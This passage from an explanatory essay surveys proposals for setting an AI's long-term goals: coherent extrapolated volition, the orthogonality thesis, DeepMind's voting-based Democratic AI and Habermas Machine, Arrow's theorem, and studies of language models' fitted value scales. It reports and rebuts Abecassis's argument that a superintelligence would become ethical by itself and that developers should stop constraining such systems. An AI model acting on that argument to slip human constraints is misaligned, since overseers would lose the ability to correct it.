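Where people still disagree, the AI should keep their options open, and it should need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people in the distant future will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That wouldn't be a good reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it all. If the predictions as a whole are too uncertain or contradictory, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely.

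CEV is also only a starting point. Humanity's improved wishes might be for a different AI, a constitution, or no AI at all, in which case the system should replace itself or switch itself off.

### How Yudkowsky qualified it

Yudkowsky admits in the essay that it was out of date within two days. He had confused a good procedure to start from with a society he would like to live in. If every change needed broad agreement, people might never correct the programmers' first attempt. He therefore no longer assumed that the starting procedure would include the rules about agreement and caution, which are the rules that make CEV sound safest.

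Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement that Yudkowsky and others edited until 2023, describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence. It recommends that developers first build an AI for limited tasks, and suggests they could agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards. It also acknowledges that phrases such as "know more" seem complicated and value-laden.

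In a 2023 note, Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in one way of combining people's wishes. Bostrom had suggested a kind of parliament in which different views bargain, and if the bargaining fails, each member has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that the best future is worth 1 and hell is worth −100. For the other 99%, failed bargaining is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do slightly better by handing over the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell, because that deal is worth 0. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who might overlook this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to build CEV.

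### One forest and two idealisations

Suppose 100 people live beside an old forest. Sixty want to clear it for farms and a factory, which would double local incomes, and 40 want to keep it. An AI improves their wishes in two ways.

The first gives everyone the facts and plenty of time to think. Twenty supporters of clearing had assumed that the forest would soon grow back, and they change sides when they learn that it won't. Thirty conservationists change sides when they learn that most of the money would go to poor families, not outside investors, as they had assumed.

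The second does the same and then has everyone live through a childhood in the forest and a childhood in poverty. Of the 70 people who now favour clearing, 45 come to love the forest too much to clear it. Five of the 30 conservationists decide that poverty matters more.

| | Clear the forest | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 |
| With facts and time to think | 70 | 30 |
| With shared experience as well | 30 | 70 |

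Both methods are reasonable readings of the proposal. A conservationist could say that people who grow up in the forest learn what it is worth. A supporter of clearing could answer that children grow attached to wherever they live, including factory towns, and that being attached to a place isn't the same as knowing its worth. The choice between the methods decides what happens to the forest, and it depends on a value judgement about which changes in a person count as improvements.

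In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) finds problems of circularity and indeterminacy in the general view that people should value whatever an idealised version of themselves would value. He doubts that such a version can be an authoritative standard, and thinks people have to create themselves, often in the present.

Yudkowsky would ask people how they want the AI to extrapolate them. He saw that nobody can define wisdom by asking what a wiser person would call wisdom, so he proposed giving people more knowledge and faster thought, asking these improved people what wisdom is, and repeating the process. This may not help in the forest dispute. After the first method, most people might regard the added childhoods as manipulation, and after the second, most might say that anyone without them had not understood the question. Most people would then approve of whichever method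 had been used on them. Yudkowsky foresaw that there might be several such stable endpoints and was content with any that gave people a good place to live, but these people disagree about whether a good place has a forest or a factory.

A better reply is that the AI should act only where reasonable idealisations agree. Both versions of the community would probably want it to prevent a forest fire, or to raise poor families' incomes without clearing the forest. They disagree about clearing, so the AI would leave that decision open, and its programmers would not have to pick a method. This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to decide which idealisations are reasonable. Waiting also preserves the forest while leaving the families poor, so it is the right policy only if a permanent loss is worse than a long delay.

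Yudkowsky acknowledged that the plan involved a value judgement, writing that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He argued that it imposes less on other people than programming the machine to pursue growth or conservation. Arbital compares people who disagree about such goals to scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on the experiment that would settle it. People might accept CEV before they knew its result. But the scientists trust the experiment because they think the electron has a definite mass whatever anyone believes, and the community may not think a forest has a definite value in the same way.

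### Would people's wishes converge?

Some disagreements would disappear with better information. Yudkowsky also expected hatred to cancel out, because two peoples who each want the other to suffer have opposing wishes, and goodwill to add up, because people such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everybody well. He accepted that humanity might still want nothing in common, and said programmers must not force an answer in that case.

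He did allow the programmers a few attempts at defining what people "want". Arbital goes further and suggests that if wishes seem to conflict everywhere, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition. It warns against making a dozen attempts, because the definition that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden. Even with three attempts, though, programmers who keep going until they find agreement are choosing a definition because it produces agreement, not because it is accurate.

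Agreement is much more likely on modest goals. As Arbital points out, people who want different pizza toppings can all want not to starve or be killed by an AI. Such agreement would support a minimum like the basic-needs criterion in *The Limits to Growth*, but it gives little guidance on what to aim for once society has met those needs.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think a very good future is more likely to come from partial moral agreement combined with trade than from everyone reaching the same view. People with different starting points are unlikely to arrive at the same highly specific values if there are no moral facts, and if there are, those facts may be too strange to motivate anyone. In the forest dispute, conservationists could pay the others to leave the trees alone without agreeing with them about what the forest is worth. But people can also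 bargain with threats, as in Cederborg's example.

People could also converge on something terrible. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which 90% of humanity, however carefully extrapolated, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. One questioner wanted Yudkowsky to rule out such results by guaranteeing certain rights. He refused, because he thought he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong, and because a guarantee would impose his own morality on everyone. He guessed that humanity's improved wishes would include a bill of rights anyway. That is a reasonable hope, but anyone who believes that rights hold whatever the majority wants has good reason to reject a system that relies on extrapolation to discover them.

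### Who is included

CEV draws on the wishes of living people, including young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals, the dead and the unborn, unless living people's extrapolated wishes would include them. Arbital argues that including animals from the start could make a mistake permanent, and that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. A minority that cared strongly about animals could still protect them if the majority were indifferent.

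Arbital acknowledges that the first two arguments would equally support consulting only the people who build the AI. It gives a further, political reason, which is that living people can protest or withdraw their support, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary for them to agree on. This may well help avoid a fight over who controls the AI, but it makes inclusion depend partly on the power to object, which has little to do with fairness. A commenter on the page suggests several alternatives, such as weighting people by their present influence or counting everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice.

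Future people raise a harder problem, because who will exist depends on what the AI does. If the community clears the forest, 1,000 people might one day live in a town there and be glad of it. If it doesn't, 200 people might live there who love the trees. The AI would have to decide before it knew whose wishes to consult. It is therefore hard to see how CEV could include future people directly, so equity between generations has to depend on how much living people would care about it. If living people, on reflection, weighed generations as Stern did, the unborn would have strong protection, but if they weighed them as Nordhaus did, people in the distant future would have almost none.

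### Can anyone check the result?

Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built such a system and looked at its plans, they might have rejected them for lacking glorious deaths in battle. If they had chosen not to look, a programming error could have destroyed them.

Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. He worried that even this would let people from the past veto the future. Someone from 1800 might have vetoed the year 2000 because of interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky thought that any good future would contain something that would horrify us. If so, the judge's horror is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. A judge could recognise a future in which everyone was dead, but could hardly tell which of the two forest outcomes was correct.

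Arbital proposes a longer procedure for the case in which most people turn out to be content with slavery:

1. The AI works out everyone's combined wishes.
2. It then predicts whether the people who contributed to the project would, after the same kind of improvement, accept the result.
3. If they would not, it starts again and leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' interests if they had unchecked power.
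4. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

The contributors can block an outcome but cannot write one, which limits the damage they could do. Still, most of humanity never gave them a veto, so the procedure's legitimacy is questionable. It is also a weak test of accuracy, because the AI predicts the contributors' votes, and if it extrapolates people badly, it will probably extrapolate the contributors badly too.

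Two other features make checking harder. A model of a person might become so detailed that it is a person, and forbidding such models could bias the predictions. Yudkowsky also guessed that seeing the AI's reasoning would harm people, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. This worry is understandable, but hiding the reasoning would deprive everyone else of the best way to find mistakes.

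### Could intelligence find the right goals by itself?

Coherent extrapolated volition would be unnecessary if a sufficiently intelligent system discovered good goals on its own. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that this might happen. He considers an AI that has to make as many paperclips as possible. Its goal leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers could not answer every such question beforehand, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal was. But learning needs a standard of success, and that standard then looks like the real final goal.

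Petersen's solution is that the AI could adjust its beliefs and its vague goals until they fit together, as people do when they work out what they really want. He then argues in four steps that this would make it ethical:

1. A coherent plan has to fit the goals of the AI's later selves. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays fails this test. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman like him who books a painful operation for a Tuesday and has to hire thugs to drag her there, because on the day she will care about the pain.
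2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between an AI's later selves and other agents that carry on its goals.
3. The same connection runs backwards to the AI's designers, and from them to other people, whose purposes help to show what the goal was for.
4. The AI therefore looks for a goal that fits with everyone's goals. This is close to CEV, and Petersen thinks it plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

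Petersen's argument is doubtful where it moves from knowing other people's goals to adopting them. Children know what their parents hoped for but often want something else. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Petersen also accepts that an AI with a goal simple enough to program directly would not need to learn it and might still be very dangerous. Because his argument requires so many claims to all be true, he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

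The inventor Max Abecassis, who lists the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as his collaborator, is far more confident. In *The Superwisdom Thesis* (2025), he argues that intelligence includes the ability to tell better from worse. He says a system that improves itself would notice efficient patterns everywhere, such as spheres, which enclose the most volume for a given surface area. It would then judge its own goals the same way and drop any that would destroy complex, well-adapted things such as human societies.

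Abecassis thinks this closes the gap between "is" and "ought", because recognising that a sphere is optimal means recognising that other shapes are worse. The geometry is objective, but other shapes are worse only for someone who wants a large volume and a small surface. An engineer designing a radiator wants a large surface, so for her the sphere is the worst shape. Respect for complex, well-adapted things also does not guarantee kindness to humans, since it would extend to the malaria parasite. The argument also leads to a risky conclusion, that developers should stop trying to constrain such systems.

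### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The main opposing view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Armstrong considers the thesis false if taken literally, so he defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. A machine whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any system that had it. Setting such goals aside, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

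One of Armstrong's arguments concerns an oracle, an AI that only answers factual questions, such as what would happen if someone took a certain action. A much simpler system with a terrible goal could ask the oracle about each possible action and choose the one that served that goal best. The combined system would be highly intelligent and still have the terrible goal. Anyone who denies that intelligence and bad goals can go together therefore has to believe that nobody could ever build such an oracle. Armstrong also quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

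The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a real AI is to have bad goals, and developers may well succeed in training AIs with good goals. Petersen's 30% is an estimate of what is likely to happen, so it conflicts with the thesis less than it first appears to. Abecassis does contradict the thesis, because he says that destructive goals are structurally impossible for a superintelligence.

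The orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral realism is true. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand, and that understanding them might be enough to motivate anyone. But he uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction and planning, so a very intelligent machine could still lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral facts. If a realist defines intelligence more richly, so that a truly intelligent mind can't miss a whole class of facts, developers would still have to find out whether their machine was intelligent in that sense. If realism is true, the thesis leaves open whether a particular AI would discover the moral facts and whether it would care about them.

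### What could make an AI's answer correct

Whether an AI could give the right answer about humanity's goals depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists, in the usual sense, think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. Constructivists think moral claims are true if they result from the right procedure of reasoning, such as Rawls's choice from behind a veil of ignorance. Anti-realists, in the sense used here, think there is no moral truth to find.

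| View | What an AI could do | The forest |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Discover the moral facts, perhaps | One side may be right even if nearly everyone disagrees |
| Constructivism | Carry out the procedure | The answer depends on which idealisation is the right procedure |
| Anti-realism | Correct factual errors and contradictions | People have to choose, and neither choice is the true one |

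If moral realism is true, an AI's answer could be correct, but no instrument could confirm it. People could compare its judgements with the ones they feel certain of. This test would reject a machine that approved of torture for fun, but in a slave-owning society it might also have rejected a machine that condemned slavery. People can also examine the AI's arguments, which is probably the best test available to a realist, though they may still dispute the premises.

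Under constructivism, checking looks more like engineering, because the AI either followed the procedure or it didn't. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* takes roughly this view. It holds that when a person says "right", the word refers to what that person's present mind would conclude after ideal reflection. The page compares this to the number of grains of sand on a beach, which nobody can count but a trustworthy superintelligence could report. Taking a pill that made you approve of murder would not make murder right, because the standard comes from the mind you have now. Arbital counts this as realism, since people can be mistaken about the answer. It also answers Moore's objection to defining "good" by saying that a correct definition need not be obvious. The comparison with sand fails at one point, because the people beside the forest disagree about what ideal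 reflection is, whereas everyone agrees on what counting is.

If anti-realism is true, an AI has less to discover but can still do some useful work. Carlsmith discusses the idea that even people who reject moral truth have a reason to avoid contradictory preferences, because others can exploit them. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They will pay a penny each time they swap a slice for one they prefer, and after three swaps they will be back to the slice they started with. An AI could point out the contradiction, and they could check it for themselves.

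On all three views, people can test some of an AI's predictions about their own minds. In the forest dispute, the AI predicted that 20 of the 60 supporters of clearing would change sides once they knew the trees wouldn't grow back. Researchers could tell the supporters this and count how many changed sides. Nobody could run the same test for the prediction about a second childhood. In Yudkowsky's terms, only short-distance extrapolations are easy to check.

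He thought human helpers should go no further than that. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He believed that a superintelligence called for different precautions, but also that CEV would have no moral authority and that nobody would have to change their mind to match it. Until an AI has shown that it predicts people's considered views much better than other people can, it should follow the same rule as human helpers and inform people, then ask them what they want.

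## AI systems that build rules and statements from people's votes

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built systems that ask people what they want instead of extrapolating it. In one set of experiments, an AI designs a rule for sharing money and tests it on players. In the other, an AI drafts a statement on a political issue, and members of a divided group say whether they endorse it. The researchers still chose the games, the questions and the way of counting votes.

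### A sharing rule designed to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to share out the proceeds of an investment game. The game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one "head" player gets 10 coins, and the three "tail" players each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player privately puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

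Suppose the head player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while each tail player has 2 and puts in both. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. The table shows how three familiar rules would divide the fund, and the share of votes the AI's rule later won against each.

| Rule | Shares depend on | Head gets | Each tail gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, since all are equal | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
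| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Each of the three rules has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for every coin put in, so players earn the most by keeping everything, and contributions fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule rewards contributing but preserves the inequality that players started with. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player in the example puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. Real head players never learned to contribute more, which left less for everyone.

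The team looked for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing under various rules, which gave them about 4,000 sets of data.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate those people. These "virtual players" voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins, because that had best predicted how real people voted.
3. An AI tried out rules on the virtual players by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the number of votes it won against a rival rule.
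4. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to play again. The results went into the next round of training.

The winning rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. The votes in the table come from 2,508 players. In the most unequal games, where tail players had only 2 coins, the AI's rule won 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, a statistical tie. It won 62.4% against human referees, whom the team had trained for about an hour and paid £2 for each vote they won.

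The team trained another AI on simulated players who always maximised their own earnings. It gave almost everything to the tail players, who hold three of the four votes. Head players responded by contributing nothing, so the tail players lost out too, and 57.2% of people preferred the original rule. Ignoring the minority hurt the majority only because the minority had coins to withhold. A poor minority would not have that protection, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense.

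The team presents the method as a way to spare AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from choosing an objective. It does spare them from defining fairness, but the team still chose to make votes the objective, give each player one vote, and assign wealth by chance. People who think they earned their wealth might vote differently from people who received it at random. The team also says its results don't support "AI government" and that elected people should keep control of implementing policies.

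### A planner for a resource that can run out

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a shared resource that players could destroy. They gave an AI planner a pool of 200 units to allocate among four players. Each player returned part of their allocation to the pool and kept the rest as earnings. The returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200, and if it reached zero it never recovered.

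If the planner hands out all 200 units and the players return 143, the pool refills and they keep 57 between them. Over 40 rounds, this earns them nearly 2,300 units. If they keep everything in the first round, they earn 200 and the game ends. But each player does best in any single round by keeping everything while the others refill the pool.

The researchers set the planner's objective in advance as the total that all players keep over the whole game. Equality isn't part of it, and the pool's survival matters only because players earn more in longer games. As written, the objective has no pure time discount, so a unit in round 40 counts as much as one in round 1.

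In the first experiment, each of 160 four-person groups played under one of four rules. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in total earnings, from 0 when everyone earns the same to nearly 1 when one person earns everything.

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
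| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| AI planner | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Players also earned about 150% more in total under the AI planner than under the best of the other rules. The low Gini figures for the first two rules reflect shared poverty, because the pool usually collapsed. The pool survived more than twice as often under the AI as under the half-and-half rule, but the share of games that kept all four players going rose only from 30% to about 36%. In simulations without the 40-round limit, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the AI, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under equal shares, though the AI's results varied enormously from game to game.

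The AI planner shared the pool more equally when it was full. When the pool was low, the planner favoured players who had returned a lot and gave nothing to those who had kept everything. These exclusions usually lasted one to five rounds, and then the planner made the player a generous offer to bring them back. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing even once was permanently excluded, because they then received nothing and had nothing to return.

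Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple formula to imitate the AI:

allocation = w × (equal share) + (1 − w) × (proportional share), where w = (pool ÷ 200)²²

With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190 units w is 0.32, at 180 it is 0.10, and at 150 it is nearly zero, so everyone gets an equal share only when the pool is almost full. In tests, new players earned as much under this formula as under the AI planner, and their earnings were more equal. A retrained AI later produced higher total earnings but distributed them less equally, and players preferred the formula. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI, because players read a clear explanation of the formula but were told only the AI's objective. Even so, their preference is a reason to doubt that total earnings was the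 right objective.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to having a machine find a rule for survival and equity, but the equity was partly luck. In games that lasted to the end under the AI planner, higher earnings went with more equality. If supporting one reliable player and dropping the other three had been the most productive policy, the same objective would have favoured it. The penalties were also mild, since a player who went five rounds without an allocation lost only a little money. If the pool were a country's food supply, five weeks without an allocation would kill people, and a Gini coefficient calculated for the survivors would leave out those deaths.

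The planner also knew exactly how much of the resource was left, information that no fisheries minister has. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the problem in networks where each person is also a local pool and exchanges overlap. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to learn auction and tax rules by similar methods.

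### The Habermas Machine

People usually state long-term goals in words, which a formula for dividing coins can't produce. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that drafts them. They called it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like this:

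1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible statements for the group.
3. A smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats this to produce several winners. The participants rank them, write criticisms of the top one, and vote again on revised versions.

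The team tested the machine on a total of 5,734 British residents. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to write statements. These mediators received some training and a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Because the mediators were amateurs and neither side could revise its draft after criticism, the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

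Criticism from participants improved the statements, and people preferred the revised version about two-thirds of the time. The revisions also gave minority opinions more weight. In groups that disagreed, 29% of members held the minority view on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one.

Groups also became less divided, as the larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions didn't change. But those groups never discussed anything, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine does better than an ordinary conversation.

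In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%. Opinion on Brexit stayed the same. The team found no sign that slanted AI drafts had caused the shifts. However, the assembly heard no expert witnesses and the AI doesn't check facts, so if a group shared a false belief, the AI would produce a well-written statement of that belief.

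### Criticism and use outside the laboratory

*Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) calls the process "deliberation without citizens" because participants rate a machine's text instead of arguing with one another. It adds that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion.

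In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) answer part of this by saying that a group statement can record disagreement, for example that members agree on one point and differ on another. That is a fair reply about consensus, but it does not address the lack of argument. Someone persuaded by a neighbour's good reason can explain to others why they changed their mind, whereas someone who has come to like a draft may find this harder.

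They also acknowledge that in large groups the search for endorsement could produce short, bland statements. Such a statement wouldn't help a minister choose between reducing extinction risk and feeding 300 million people. They suggest starting with small groups and combining the results. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then combine these statements in two more stages. Residents could check the statement at each stage, though a view held by one person at every table might disappear at the first stage.

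There is little evidence of how these systems work in real politics. In 2025, Oleart and Palomo Hernández wrote that DeepMind had used the Habermas Machine only in experiments and didn't intend to release it to the public. Stanford researchers have piloted a different platform, DELiberationIO, with the government of Washington, DC, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, on the grounds that human attention now limits these systems more than the machines do. But Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

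### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a machine could predict everyone's rankings perfectly. It would still need an aggregation rule to combine them, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 would apply to that rule. Arrow set four conditions:

- **Consistency:** whatever rankings the voters have, the rule gives a complete group ranking without contradictions. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
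- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on where they put C.
- **No dictator:** there is no single voter whose preferences always decide the group's.

With two or more voters and three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. For example, three voters might be choosing whether a government should put extinction risk ("safety"), basic needs or the climate first.

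| Voter | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Safety | Needs | Climate |
| Sam | Needs | Climate | Safety |
| Tariq | Climate | Safety | Needs |

Rosa and Tariq prefer safety to needs. Rosa and Sam prefer needs to climate. Sam and Tariq prefer climate to safety. Each majority is two to one, and together they form a cycle, although no voter has contradictory preferences. If the three vote on one pair and then put the winner against the remaining option, the option held back until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

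For a rule that treats the three voters alike and the three options alike, the proof is short. By independence, the rule has to treat every two-to-one split the same way:

1. If the two win, the example above produces a circle.
2. If the one wins, it produces a circle in the other direction.
3. If the split counts as a tie, suppose that Rosa and Sam both rank safety first, needs second and climate third, while Tariq's order is needs, climate, safety. Safety ties with needs and also with climate, so needs and climate must tie with each other. But all three voters prefer needs to climate, so unanimity forbids a tie.

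Arrow's full theorem covers unequal treatment as well, as long as nobody is a dictator.

The Schulze method gives up independence. When three majorities form a circle, it discards the narrowest one. Suppose nine people have these rankings:

| People | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety | Needs | Climate |
| 3 | Needs | Climate | Safety |
| 2 | Climate | Safety | Needs |

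Suppose nine people rank three AI-written statements, about safety, needs and climate. Safety beats needs by 6 to 3, needs beats climate by 7 to 2, and climate beats safety by 5 to 4. The Schulze method discards the last result, which is the narrowest, and safety wins. But if the language model had never drafted the statement about needs, climate would have won by 5 to 4. The winner therefore depends on whether a losing statement was on the ballot, even when nobody's opinion of safety or climate changes. Tessler and colleagues say they took no special steps to make their 16 drafts represent the group's range of views, beyond preventing exact duplicates. The Schulze method does stop near-copies from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes every draft.

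Voters in the example can also gain by lying. The three people who put safety last could pretend to prefer climate to needs. Climate would then beat both rivals by 5 to 4, and they would get their second choice instead of their last. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule under which three or more options can win either lets one voter dictate the result, leaves something to chance, or sometimes rewards lying. Koster and colleagues avoided the problem in their investment game by offering only two rules at a time and making each rule's chance of being played again equal to its share of the vote. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn to manipulate the Habermas Machine, and that its complexity makes the effects hard to predict.

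One way around Arrow's theorem is to measure how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine did this, and the team tried both adding up everyone's support and looking only at the least satisfied person. Someone must then judge whether one person's support is as strong as another's, and people can exaggerate. Another way is to hope that circles are rare. They can't arise when the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Safety, needs and climate don't lie along a line, so circles are relatively likely when people vote on society's long-term goals.

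### What endorsement can justify

People who will live under a rule have a right to a say in it, and their agreement gives the rule an authority that no forecast or proof can. Consulting them can also improve the rule. Tessler and colleagues describe how American officials once planned to allocate kidneys by waiting time and expected extra years of life. Critics objected that this discriminated against older people, and after public consultation a new formula weighed ten factors. The process took 20 years, which is a good reason to try faster methods.

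Votes give a rule or statement authority only for the people asked and the options they saw. The virtual assembly's votes on asylum policy came from British residents and excluded would-be asylum seekers abroad. Players in the investment game chose one rule over another but could not reject both.

Future generations are the largest group without a vote, and the pool game gives little guidance on how to treat them. The same four people played every round, so a player who returned units in one round could expect a share in the next. If each group played one round and left the remainder to strangers, players would gain nothing by returning units. The AI also could not use its main sanction, withholding later allocations, on a generation that had already died.

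Several proposals would give future people someone to speak for them:

- **Official guardians.** Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions but can't overrule them. Living politicians appoint such guardians and can weaken them. Hungary created an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and folded the post into a general ombudsman's office in 2012.
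- **Role-play.** In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living in 2060. This may make people more patient, but they still bring the values of their own time.
- **Extra votes for parents.** The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents should vote on behalf of their children. That helps only people already born, and parents may simply vote twice for what they want themselves.
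- **Higher thresholds.** A constitution could require a two-thirds majority for any irreversible decision. This protects a forest from being cleared, but it could also block a law to cut emissions if someone argued that its effects were irreversible.

If proxies for future people can vote, someone also has to decide how many proxies there are. Suppose 100 living people vote 60 to 40 to use up a resource, and every proxy votes to save it. The resource is used up if there are 19 proxies but saved if there are 21. Giving every future person an equal vote would leave the living with almost no influence if Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is anywhere near right, so people alive now have to choose a smaller number.

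An AI could also vote on behalf of future people, much as the Habermas Machine predicts how living people will rank statements. The Habermas Machine bases its predictions on an opinion each person has written, and researchers can check them against the person's real ranking. But someone born in 2150 hasn't written an opinion and can't correct a wrong prediction. A language model voting for them would have to rely on text by people who lived long before them, and on whatever its developers had trained it to prefer.

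## What language models say they value, and whether it holds together

Researchers measure the preferences that language models pick up in training by giving the models thousands of choices and checking whether the answers fit a single scale of value. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the answers do fit such a scale, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. It concluded that AI systems have already acquired value systems of their own. Experiments in 2026 support the weaker claim that models have fairly steady leanings on broad questions, but that their finer trade-offs, which a planner needs most, change with the wording and the setting.

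### Forced choices and a fitted scale

Mazeika's team, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, so that any bias toward the first option would cancel out. They tested 23 models, all since superseded.

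To "prefer" one outcome here means only to pick it more often than the other. To be coherent, the preferences must cover every pair of outcomes, if only by treating the two as equal, and contain no circles like the one in the three voters' majorities. Real answers are never perfectly tidy, so Mazeika and colleagues used a statistical model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the score wobbles from one question to the next. The chance that the AI picks x over y is then

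P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function, used here to turn a gap in scores into a probability. If x scores 1.0 on average, y scores 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the gap is 0.6 and its standard deviation is also 0.6. Dividing one by the other gives 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the AI should pick x about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the scores to bring the predicted percentages as close as possible to the observed ones. If the match is very close, one scale can represent the AI's choices.

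The fitted scale had less error for models that did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects (the correlation between exam accuracy and error was −76.7%). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also gave a gamble a value closer to the average value of its possible prizes. Translating the questions, adding typing errors or placing the questions after long stretches of unrelated computer code barely changed the rankings.

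### Lives, politics and time

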